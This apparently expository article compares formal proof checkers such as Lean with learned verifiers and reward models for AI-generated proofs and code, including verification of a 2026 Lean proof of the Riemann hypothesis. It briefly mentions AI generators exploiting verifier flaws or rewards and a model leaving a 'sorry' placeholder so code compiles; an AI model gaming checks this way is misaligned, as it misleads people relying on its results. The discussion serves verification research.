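# Formal Proof Checkers and Learned Verifiers in AI Theorem Proving and Code Generation

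## Proposing and checking: the basic ideas

An AI system that proves theorems or writes programs often makes many attempts at a problem and keeps only one. A generator, usually a large language model, proposes candidate proofs or programs, and a verifier accepts, rejects or scores each one. Some verifiers are ordinary programs that follow fixed rules. For example, a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof, and a test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Other verifiers are models trained to judge candidates. Even a language model that is wrong 99 times in 100 can be useful if the verifier reliably picks out the correct attempt. The system's reliability therefore depends mostly on the verifier, and researchers disagree about which kind is reliable enough.

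### One theorem and one program

*Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes on the proof-checking system of the same name, defines a number n as odd when there is some k with n = 2k + 1. To prove that 3 is odd, a generator has to supply a suitable k and a proof that the equation holds. The candidate `⟨1, by decide⟩` supplies k = 1 and instructs Lean to settle 3 = 2·1 + 1 by calculation. Lean does so and accepts the candidate. If the generator had supplied k = 2, the equation would have been 3 = 5 and Lean would have rejected the candidate. The verdict does not depend on whether the value of k came from a mathematician, a language model or a guess.

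Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, has a comparable example for code. The task is to write a function fib(n) that returns the nth Fibonacci number, starting from fib(0) = 0 and fib(1) = 1. The candidate returns n when n is below 2, and otherwise adds fib(n − 1) and fib(n − 2). The verifier consists of three tests, which check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The candidate is correct and passes all three. Now suppose the generator had instead written a function that returns n when n is below 2 and 55 otherwise. It would also pass all three tests, but it is wrong for almost every input, starting with fib(2), which should be 1.

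### Two ways to be wrong

Accepting the function that returns 55 for every n from 2 upwards is a false acceptance. The opposite error, a false rejection, is rejecting a correct candidate. A test that called fib(50) with a limit of a few seconds would reject the correct fib, because the function recomputes the same values and would need tens of billions of calls (if speed is part of the task, the rejection is fair). Answer checkers make the same kind of error when they compare text character by character and reject a student's 0.5 because the key has 1/2. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) avoids this in its mathematics problems by using a program that tests whether two expressions are equivalent.

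The false acceptance rate is the probability that a verifier accepts a candidate that is wrong. The true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts one that is right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, writes these as f and τ and lets both vary from task to task, since a verifier may be strict on one problem and lax on another. Neither rate directly gives what a user most wants to know, namely how many of the accepted candidates are right. That depends on the generator too. Suppose it produces 1,000 candidates of which 10 are right, and the verifier accepts 90% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. It then accepts 9 right candidates and 99 wrong ones, so only one accepted candidate in twelve is right. If p is the probability that a candidate is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct is

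$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + f(1-p)}$$

and Iyengar calls this the precision.

A proof checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a statement that its logic does not entail. A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct candidate. Either property is trivial to achieve alone with a useless verifier, since one that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

When a system can keep sampling, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, point out that after a false rejection the system can draw more candidates until the verifier accepts a correct one. (A verifier might reject every correct solution to some problem, but they doubt this happens much in practice.) After a false acceptance, the system stops and returns the wrong answer. They therefore class proof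 checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which have no false acceptances, and class both unit tests and language models acting as judges as imperfect verifiers.

### Verdicts and rankings

The verifiers described so far accept or reject a candidate, but many trained verifiers return a number instead. Stroebl and colleagues distinguish verification, which accepts or rejects each candidate on its own against a standard of correctness, from ranking, which picks the best of several. They concede that people sometimes call rankers verifiers too and that the boundary can blur.

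The difference is clearest when every candidate is wrong. A yes-or-no verifier can reject them all, so the system returns nothing and the user knows it failed, whereas a ranking still puts one of the wrong candidates first. Setting a threshold, such as accepting anything above 0.9, turns a score into a verdict, but it requires more than ranking does. The scores must not only put the candidates for a single problem in the right order but also be comparable across problems, so that 0.9 means roughly the same thing on a hard problem as on an easy one.

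### Proof assistants, test suites and reward models

A proof assistant is a program that provides a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs, and checks every step of a proof down to the axioms. The official Lean tutorial contrasts this with automated theorem proving, where programs search for proofs and often give up guaranteed soundness for speed and power. Leonardo de Moura launched Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and by March 2026 its community library, Mathlib, held 266,437 theorems. Rocq's developers trace it to 1984, when Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet implemented a logic called the Calculus of Constructions at the French institute INRIA. It was called Coq until the developers polled their users and renamed it. Isabelle can host several logics, but most of its users work in Isabelle/HOL, the version for higher-order logic. People use all three proof assistants for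 mathematics and for proving that software does what it should. All three also offer tools that search for proofs, and a small core (in Lean and Rocq, the kernel) must approve any proof they find. The style in which a proof is written does not affect this check. For example, Freer and Subramanian write one short proof in three styles, and Lean turns all three into the same object before checking it.

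A test suite is a collection of inputs with the expected output for each, plus a program that runs the candidate on them. SWEBOK's *Software Testing*, a chapter of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as checking a program's behaviour on "a finite set of test cases" from a domain that is usually infinite. A test suite is mechanical because anyone can reproduce its verdict by running the tests again, without using judgement. It is not sound, because a program can be right on every input tested and wrong on others. The exception is a program with so few possible inputs that the tests can cover them all. Freer and Subramanian prove in Lean that encrypting a one-bit message twice with the same one-bit key gives back the message. The proof goes through the four combinations of message and key one at a time, and four tests would establish just as much. Tests cannot cover every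 input to fib, because there are infinitely many.

A failed test shows conclusively that the program is wrong, provided that the expected output is right. A proof checker, by contrast, establishes the statement when it accepts a proof. A rejection leaves the statement open, since a different proof may exist.

A reward model reads a problem and a candidate and returns a number. It is trained on answers that people or programs have already compared or marked. Lambert describes two kinds that matter for reasoning. Suppose the problem is to add up the primes below 20, which makes 77, and the candidate shows each addition. An outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution. Many compute a probability at every token, or word fragment, and the system then combines these. The training labels depend only on the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out to give 77 is labelled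 correct. A process reward model scores each addition separately, and people or programs have to label the individual steps to train it.

A shortcut is to instruct a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) groups judges with reward models as "weak verifiers", imperfect but better than chance, and notes that combining them takes care because reward models return scores and judges return yes-or-no decisions. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, the judge sees the correct answer and only has to decide whether the proposed one agrees with it. Judging a new proof is harder because there is no correct answer to compare it with. All of these models are called "learned verifiers", and none of them is sound, because no rule of logic guarantees that their scores or decisions are correct.

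### Putting a verifier to work

In best-of-n sampling, a system draws n candidates for a problem and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, without changing the generator. With a yes-or-no verifier, the system accepts any candidate that passes, or keeps drawing until one passes.

Rejection sampling uses the same scores to change the generator. A developer draws several candidates for each of many problems, keeps those with the best scores, and trains the generator on them as if they were worked examples. The name comes from statistics, where it means replacing a distribution that is hard to sample from with a simpler one and discarding the draws that fail a check. The developer can pick the best candidates for each problem or across all problems. In Lambert's example, there are five problems with four candidates each. Keeping the top candidate for each problem gives one training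 example per problem. Keeping the five highest scores overall gives two examples from the third problem, with scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and none from the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6. Lambert warns in *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling*, a lecture that accompanies the book, that the second rule can tilt the training data towards easy problems.

Reinforcement learning turns this into a loop. It samples answers to many problems, adjusts the generator to make high-reward answers more likely, and repeats. The reward can come from a reward model or from a program that, for example, returns 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. When a program provides the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some developers give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

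If the checker accepts a wrong output in best-of-n sampling, it spoils one answer. In rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, the generator trains on that output and learns to produce more like it.

None of these methods can succeed on a problem unless a right candidate turns up at some point. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the word coverage for the share of problems for which at least one of n candidates is correct. Programmers know the same quantity as pass@k, with k for the number of candidates. If each candidate for a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n is correct is

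$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p at 1%, a hundred candidates give a 63% chance of at least one success, and five hundred give more than 99%. The formula applies to one problem at a time, so using an average p can be badly misleading. If a generator solves half its problems with probability 20% per attempt and never solves the other half, its average p is 10%, but its coverage cannot rise above 50% however many candidates it generates.

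To estimate coverage, researchers draw N candidates for a problem, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random k of the N would include at least one of them:

$$1-\binom{N-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If two of ten candidates are correct, a random sample of five will include at least one of them about 78% of the time. The count of correct candidates has to be based on ground truth, or the best available substitute, not on the verifier being evaluated.

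A system usually submits a single answer, so besides coverage it needs a way to select a correct candidate. Iyengar writes the probability of success as the probability that a correct candidate exists multiplied by the probability that the system selects it, given that it exists. Drawing more candidates raises the first probability but does not by itself make a correct candidate easier to recognise. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) states this separation as a formal proposition.

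### Three positions

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides verifiers into symbolic, learned and hybrid types. This scheme is useful, but it puts test suites in the same category as proof checkers, which obscures the difference in soundness between them. The positions in the debate over which verifier to rely on don't quite match these three categories.

One approach is to accept only work that a proof checker has passed. This ensures soundness but requires writing everything in a formal language, and Freer and Subramanian report that ambitious projects routinely have to build missing parts of the library before they can state their target theorem. Another is to trust a learned verifier, which can read ordinary mathematical prose and code as written. The third is to combine them, typically by using a learned score to guide the search and a proof checker to make the final decision.

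Which of these is right depends on questions that evidence can at least partly settle. Trust in learned verifiers rests heavily on the idea that judging a proof is easier than writing one. It also requires that the verifier hold up when a generator draws thousands of candidates or trains against it, since both tend to find errors it misses. Relying only on proof checkers requires that they have no faults an AI prover could exploit, and that the formal statement match what its author meant, which no kernel can test. Strictness also matters, because each kind of check accepts only part of the correct work that a strong search produces, and the parts may differ greatly in size.

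## The case for accepting only machine-checked proofs

The strictest position on AI-written mathematics is to accept a proof only after a proof checker has passed it. Many of its supporters work on or with Lean, including Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who adds some conditions. On this view, the search for a proof can be arbitrarily large and unreliable, because a reader has to trust only the small program that checks the result. Freer and Subramanian compare the arrangement to cryptography, where a prover sends a short certificate and the verifier checks it without trusting the prover.

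Mathematicians have also relied on this arrangement to manage large collaborations. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) set out to determine which of 4,694 simple algebraic laws, such as x·y = y·x, imply which others, a total of 22,028,942 questions. That was too many for human moderators to review each contribution, as they had in earlier online collaborations. Volunteers and automated provers instead submitted their contributions in Lean, which checked them. The project had settled every question by April 2025.

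Lean's developers are similarly guarded about AI. Lean's reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs. It classes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This is a worst-case assumption, and Lean's design is meant to be reliable even when it is true.

### From tactic script to kernel

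In Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type of natural numbers. To check a proof, Lean works out the type of a term and compares it with the type that the theorem announces. Freer and Subramanian prove that if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold:

```
theorem and_swap (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
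  · exact h.left
```

The lines after `by` are a script of tactics, which are small programs that build a proof piece by piece. The name `h` stands for the assumption that p and q both hold. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal q ∧ p into two goals, q and p. The half of the assumption called `h.right` proves q, and `exact` supplies it for that goal. `h.left` settles p in the same way. From this script Lean assembles a proof term:

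```
And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel receives only the term, not the script. It infers that `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` a proof of p. `And.intro` turns a proof of any a and a proof of any b into a proof of a ∧ b, so the whole term is a proof of q ∧ p. This matches the theorem, so the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty tactic had assembled `And.intro h.left h.right` instead, the kernel would have inferred p ∧ q, found that this differs from q ∧ p, and rejected the term.

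Most tactics do far more than these. For example, `simp` searches for a chain of simplifications that closes the goal. A language model that writes tactic scripts adds another layer of search. A bug in any of these layers can waste time or leave a true theorem unproved, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel is correct. Freer and Subramanian put the official kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++.

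A proof can also appeal to axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three:

- `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal.
- `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal once a construction has merged them, which is how one can build the integers from pairs of natural numbers.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one.

The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. It also exposes `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile, regardless of why it was left in. Freer and Subramanian warn that a language model may leave a `sorry` in its code just to get it to compile, without any intention to deceive.

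### Protected theorems instead of stored proofs

Lean keeps the proof term, so anyone can check it again later. LCF, an older proof assistant that Robin Milner built in the 1970s, doesn't need stored proofs. Milner designed the programming language ML for it. In LCF, "theorem" is a protected data type. The rules of inference are functions inside the kernel, and ML's type system prevents any other code from creating a value of that type. To derive q ∧ p from p ∧ q, a program passes the theorem p ∧ q to one function that returns the theorem q and to another that returns the theorem p, and then passes both results to a function that returns q ∧ p. The program can run any other code between these calls. Once the theorem exists, the system can discard the steps that produced it. Isabelle, HOL Light and HOL4 all descend from LCF.

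Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks Lean has the worse design. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) calls stored proofs dead weight. They take up a lot of memory, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an unsound proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He was writing in July 2026, after a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture (an open problem about sequences of whole numbers) had passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker called nanoda.

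Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel has to do, including its built-in support for elaborate recursive data types. Isabelle/HOL constructs such types from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot lead to a contradiction. He recommends that anyone who cares mainly about soundness use HOL Light, HOL4 or, better still, Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

Lean's developers responded to that summer's faults by adding more checkers. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) that a bug in one checker will, with luck, be absent from the others. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced `lake check --paranoid`, a command that runs a finished proof through the official kernel and four others. One of these, Breitner's con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency.

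Paulson's point about the track record is a good reason to doubt that an arbitrary second checker will help, but it applies less to a checker proved correct. Stored proofs also let other people repeat the check in a program they choose, whereas an LCF system without such a record has to rerun the original script in the same kernel.

### Why more sampling can only help

The central argument for proof checkers is about what happens when a generator makes many attempts. Suppose it draws n candidates for a problem, each correct with probability p, independently of the others. As before, f is the false acceptance rate and τ the true acceptance rate. The probability that the verifier accepts at least one wrong candidate is

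$$1-\bigl(1-f(1-p)\bigr)^n$$

and the probability that it accepts at least one correct candidate is

$$1-(1-\tau p)^n.$$

If the checker is sound, f is zero, so the first probability is zero for every n, while the second never falls as n grows. Extra candidates cost money but cannot make the answer worse. For formal proofs, τ is also close to 1, since the kernel accepts any valid proof that it has the time and memory to finish checking. The system therefore solves nearly every problem for which the generator finds a proof, so its success rate is close to its coverage.

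If a verifier's false-acceptance rate f is even slightly above zero, it will probably accept a wrong candidate after enough attempts at a problem that the generator cannot solve. For a verifier that accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand, the chance of this is 63% after a thousand candidates and above 99.99% after ten thousand.

A sound checker has a false acceptance rate of zero on any set of candidates, whether or not they are independent, and even if they come from a generator trained to fool it. A learned verifier's measured rate applies only to candidates like those in the test. A stronger generator may make different kinds of mistakes, and the rate may then be much higher.

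The argument still depends on a kernel without faults and a formal statement that says what its author meant.

### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Some people might conclude that the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others might say that the code proves very little, given that Lean had recently had a soundness bug and that AI systems exploit whatever earns them a reward. Buzzard rejects both views in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog. He thinks that Lean code carries real evidence, but that people have to test it first if an AI wrote it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists the four questions that Buzzard wants answered:

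1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Matching the statement is a job for people, because Lean will compile a false statement as readily as a true one. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero, so that 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Among the OpenAI results with Lean code, he counted about 38 where the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had never claimed that it did.)

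Compiling a formal proof can take serious hardware. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents worked largely on their own for eleven days and produced 13 million lines of Lean. People wrote only the one-line statement of the goal. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. He had also put the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

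Code that compiles may not prove what it appears to. For example, a changed definition can make a familiar-looking statement trivial. In May 2025 Jason Rute argued on Lean's community chat for a checker that would be safe to use on AI-generated proofs, proof bounties and enormous libraries. He wanted any failure to match the statement to be treated as seriously as a kernel bug (Rute, 2025).

Lean's tool for this is `comparator`. Whoever poses the problem writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. The prover supplies a solution file containing a theorem of the same name. A settings file lists the theorems to compare and the axioms the solution may use, normally the standard three. `comparator` then builds the solution in a sandbox, exports the result, and checks that the statement is the same, that no other axioms appear, and that the kernel accepts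 the proof. According to Lean's documentation, the guarantee assumes that the sandbox is secure and the kernel is correct. If the user switches on nanoda as a second checker, only one of the two checkers needs to be correct.

Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems divides the work the same way. People review each new problem before it is posted, and `comparator` verifies the solutions automatically.

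Buzzard recommends running the proof through several kernels with the `--paranoid` option to rule out a kernel bug. He notes that nobody had yet checked many of the OpenAI results against all four questions, though he had no reason to expect failures.

The record so far favours formal proof. Three of the OpenAI papers, all without Lean code, were retracted over a sign error. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports a similar pattern across AI mathematics. By 20 November 2026, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed to be retracted, while several without one had been. This is encouraging, but many of those results were only weeks old.

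### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The fullest application of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided work. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and the Lean source code, with no paper. The code ran to about 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, so no referee could read it in the usual way.

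Stating the theorem formally was easy because Mathlib already had a statement, from a project that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the year before. Under this statement, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero has real part ½, unless s is 1 or one of the "trivial" zeros (−2, −4, −6 and so on). The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Other people had written and vetted the statement before the proof existed, an advantage few new theorems have.

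Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the code on the day of the release and published the results of each check as it finished. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all the modules compiled without errors. The 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the library. The five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. (Besides the Riemann hypothesis itself, they include its generalisation to a wider family called Dirichlet L-functions.)

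Some checks were still running when Sutherland last updated the page, at 22:05 UTC. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof had also passed the official kernel, `comparator` and con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche. The main checks, including these, stand as follows.

| Check | Material | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
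| Official kernel, through `leanchecker` | 175,187 modules | accepted | finished about 18:17 UTC, 20 November |
| nanoda | full exported proof | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | full exported proof | accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| con-leche, comparison mode | five theorems against the challenge file | all match | finished 21:19 UTC, 20 November |
| lean4lean | 175,187 modules | accepted, five after a rerun | finished about 21:55 UTC, 20 November |
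| Official kernel | full exported proof | accepted | overnight, on a single thread |
| `comparator` | Riemann hypothesis against Mathlib's statement | match | overnight |
| con-ron | full exported proof | accepted | by 21 November |

The problems along the way were all false rejections or refusals. The checker lean4lean hit its default step limit on five modules and passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof at first because they did not support one of its data types. These problems only caused delay and were not evidence against the proof.

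Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Sutherland's checks. Sutherland posted the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat the checks without relying on Claude, which had also helped to write the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code themselves and arrived at the same exported proof. The checkers ran on this export, which is inert data, so malicious code in the source could not interfere with them. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities went through Buzzard's four questions in order, answered yes to the first three and no to the last, and certified the proof.

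The size of the proof shows why supporters of accepting only machine-checked proofs insist on an error rate of zero. con-leche checked 1,468,418 declarations, meaning definitions, lemmas and theorems. If a verifier let a mistake through in one declaration in a million, independently each time, the chance that all of them were right would be about 23%.

Large proofs are also difficult for the checkers to handle. The exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check it, so Paulson's complaint about dead weight has some merit. De Moura had warned in October that external checking in its current form would not scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some Lean users were proposing.

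Torres recounts that another proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, which the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it. Months of expert reading had not established whether the draft was correct, whereas certifying seventeen million lines of Lean had taken a day. However, the people who found the problems had used AI models, which is a point in favour of learned verifiers.

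### A certificate without an explanation

Mathematicians can't learn from these checks why the Riemann hypothesis is true. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day from most to least "digested". A result on the Euler equations for fluids comes first because it has a readable paper as well as a Lean proof. Next is a result on the related Navier–Stokes equations, whose paper is technically readable and has a clear strategy but still needs to be written up properly. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. Tao expected that digesting it would take some time, but thought having a human author to ask would help.

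Aaronson was confident the proof would stand, but wrote that mathematicians would be satisfied only when they could "explain and distill and reconstruct the ideas for themselves". He thought this would probably take years. According to Torres's summary, Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it.

A kernel accepts a long, muddled proof as readily as a short, elegant one, so a search that only has to satisfy the kernel need not produce clear proofs. Alpöge at first explained the lack of a paper by saying that the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said he had given up on producing anything readable and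 suspected that most of the material was unnecessary.

People have verified a proof before fully understanding it. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had lingering doubts about one of his own theorems, and a team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), the team verified and even simplified the argument "without fully understanding the proof". But Scholze had written the proof himself and could explain what it was meant to do.

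Readers of the Riemann proof have to start from the code, but by the end of the first day a group of them had published a map of the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components. On their reading, the hypothesis follows in two well-understood steps from one hard estimate, a bound on certain sums over the primes. They had Lean check separately that the estimate implies the hypothesis. Mathematicians therefore know which part of the 17 million lines to study first. The proof of the estimate seems to draw on much of modern number theory, including theta lifts, Galois representations and bounds on Galois cohomology.

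## The case for learned verifiers

A proof checker can check only arguments written in its formal language, and mathematicians still write most of their work in ordinary prose. More than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code for a kernel to check. Outside mathematics, hardly anyone writes arguments formally. Supporters of learned verifiers conclude that a verifier for ordinary language is worth having even if it makes mistakes, because no sound checker is available for most reasoning.

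The easiest substitute is to compare a candidate's final answer with a known one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. A model can reach the right answer through faulty logic or lucky errors, and a problem that asks for a proof often has no answer to compare, since the problem itself states the conclusion. Suppose the task is to prove that n³ − n is always divisible by 6, and a candidate tests n from 1 to 10 and stops. The conclusion is true, but the tests don't prove it for n = 11 or any larger number. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) lists generalizing from examples among the common faults of AI-written proofs, along with circular arguments, extra assumptions and invented theorems.

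A learned verifier can also return more than pass or fail. If it reports that the seventh step divides by a quantity that might be zero, the generator has a specific error to repair. Partial credit separates a nearly finished proof from a hopeless one, so the system can choose which to keep working on. Lean also reports where a proof fails, but only after someone has formalised it.

Competition results support the case up to a point. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's formal systems finished one point short of gold at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In 2025 Google and OpenAI both reached gold with systems that worked entirely in ordinary language. OpenAI credited its result to moving beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards" in an announcement reproduced in the forum post *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*.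 But Seed-Prover, which writes its proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems that year, so working in ordinary language was not the only way to achieve that result.

### Outcome reward models

The earliest learned verifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but later designs respond to their faults. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI used 8,500 school arithmetic problems of two to eight steps each. They trained a generator on worked solutions, then drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. On new problems they used best-of-n sampling, drawing 100 solutions and choosing the one the verifier scored highest. With enough training data, this helped about as much as making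 the generator 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier to estimate, after every token, the chance that the solution would be correct. It learned more slowly than a version that scored only the finished solution, but ended up performing better. They suspected that the extra predictions encouraged it to follow the reasoning instead of memorising answers.

The researchers also had reasons to doubt how closely the verifier followed each solution's reasoning. The labels counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right answer by luck. A large generator with a small verifier did better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to them that the verifier often relied on coarse cues. Accuracy began to fall when they drew more than about 400 solutions per problem.

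### Scoring each step

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), also at OpenAI, paid people to label individual solution steps as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The labels they trained on stop at the first wrong step, so they mark exactly where an incorrect solution goes wrong.

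The process reward model they trained gives each step i a probability pᵢ of being correct. To compare whole solutions of k steps, the system multiplies these together:

$$\text{score}=\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i$$

Adding up the primes below 20 takes seven additions. If the model scores each addition 0.98, the solution's score is the product, 0.87. If it scores one of them 0.2, the product drops to 0.18, even if a later error cancels the first and the total comes out at 77. Multiplying the scores has the side effect of favouring short solutions. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 each scores only 0.67, though none of its steps is more doubtful than those in the shorter solution.

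Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared three ways of choosing among them. Choosing with a process reward model gave a correct answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote. The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the process model scored 72.9%, the outcome model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

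The two models in the main comparison had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that trained step-scoring and outcome-scoring models on identical solutions, using the large process model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. They argue that a model trained only on outcomes must infer where a failed solution went wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so labelling one more as failed adds little information. An earlier study by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues had found no difference in final accuracy between the two kinds of label on school arithmetic. Lightman and colleagues attribute the different result to that study's smaller scale.

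All these tests counted a chosen solution as correct if its final answer was correct. They show that step scores help find right answers, but provide less evidence about whether the chosen reasoning was valid.

Lightman and colleagues also had labellers focus on solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current verifier had scored highly, since the verifier had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. They estimated that this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. DeepSeek later built a training cycle on the same idea, using proofs whose errors its verifier was likely to miss.

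### Step labels without human labellers

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers soon looked for automatic ones. *PRO-Step* (2026) traces this work to two systems from 2024, Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM. The basic method is to cut a solution off after a given step, have a generator finish it several times, and count how many of the completions reach the known answer. If seven of eight completions reach 77 when they start after the third addition, but only one of eight does when they start after the fourth, the fourth addition is probably wrong.

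This method again uses the final answer to judge each step, but a generator can recover from a bad step, or fail after a good one because the remaining steps are hard. The method also doesn't work for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

*LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from a proof checker. In its benchmark, a proof in ordinary language counts as correct if a Lean version compiles and a reviewing model confirms that the prose steps match the formal ones. The trained verifier reads only the theorem and the numbered prose steps, so it can check a new proof that nobody has formalised. The labels are less reliable than Lean itself because the reviewing model can misjudge whether the steps match.

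### Verifiers that write a critique

Early reward models produced a score without written reasoning. *Generative Verifiers* trains a language model to write out its check before giving a verdict, which helps it detect subtle errors. GenPRM does the same for individual steps. A system can return the critique to the generator as feedback, and it can sample many critiques of the same proof and combine them.

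A common rule is to accept a proof only if every critique passes it. If each critique finds a particular flaw with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all n miss it is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each critique has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, 64 critiques all miss it about once in 850 times. Rejecting a proof when any critique faults it also makes false rejections more common. If each critique wrongly faults a correct proof 1% of the time, the proof has a 53% chance of passing all 64. Repetition doesn't help with a flaw that the model never detects.

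A written critique doesn't guarantee that the model followed the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues gave the same model different instructions for judging 204 contest proofs. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, 58% were. Reinforcement learning on human-graded proofs removed most of this sensitivity to the prompt. With one proof-specific prompt, the training raised the share of accepted proofs that were correct from 23% to 54%.

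Mahdavi and colleagues then tested the trained judge on hard problems with numerical answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Among the solutions the judge accepted, the share with the right answer went from 60% to 63%, a change within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mostly become stricter and better at spotting missing justifications, without reasoning better about the mathematics.

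### DeepSeekMath-V2

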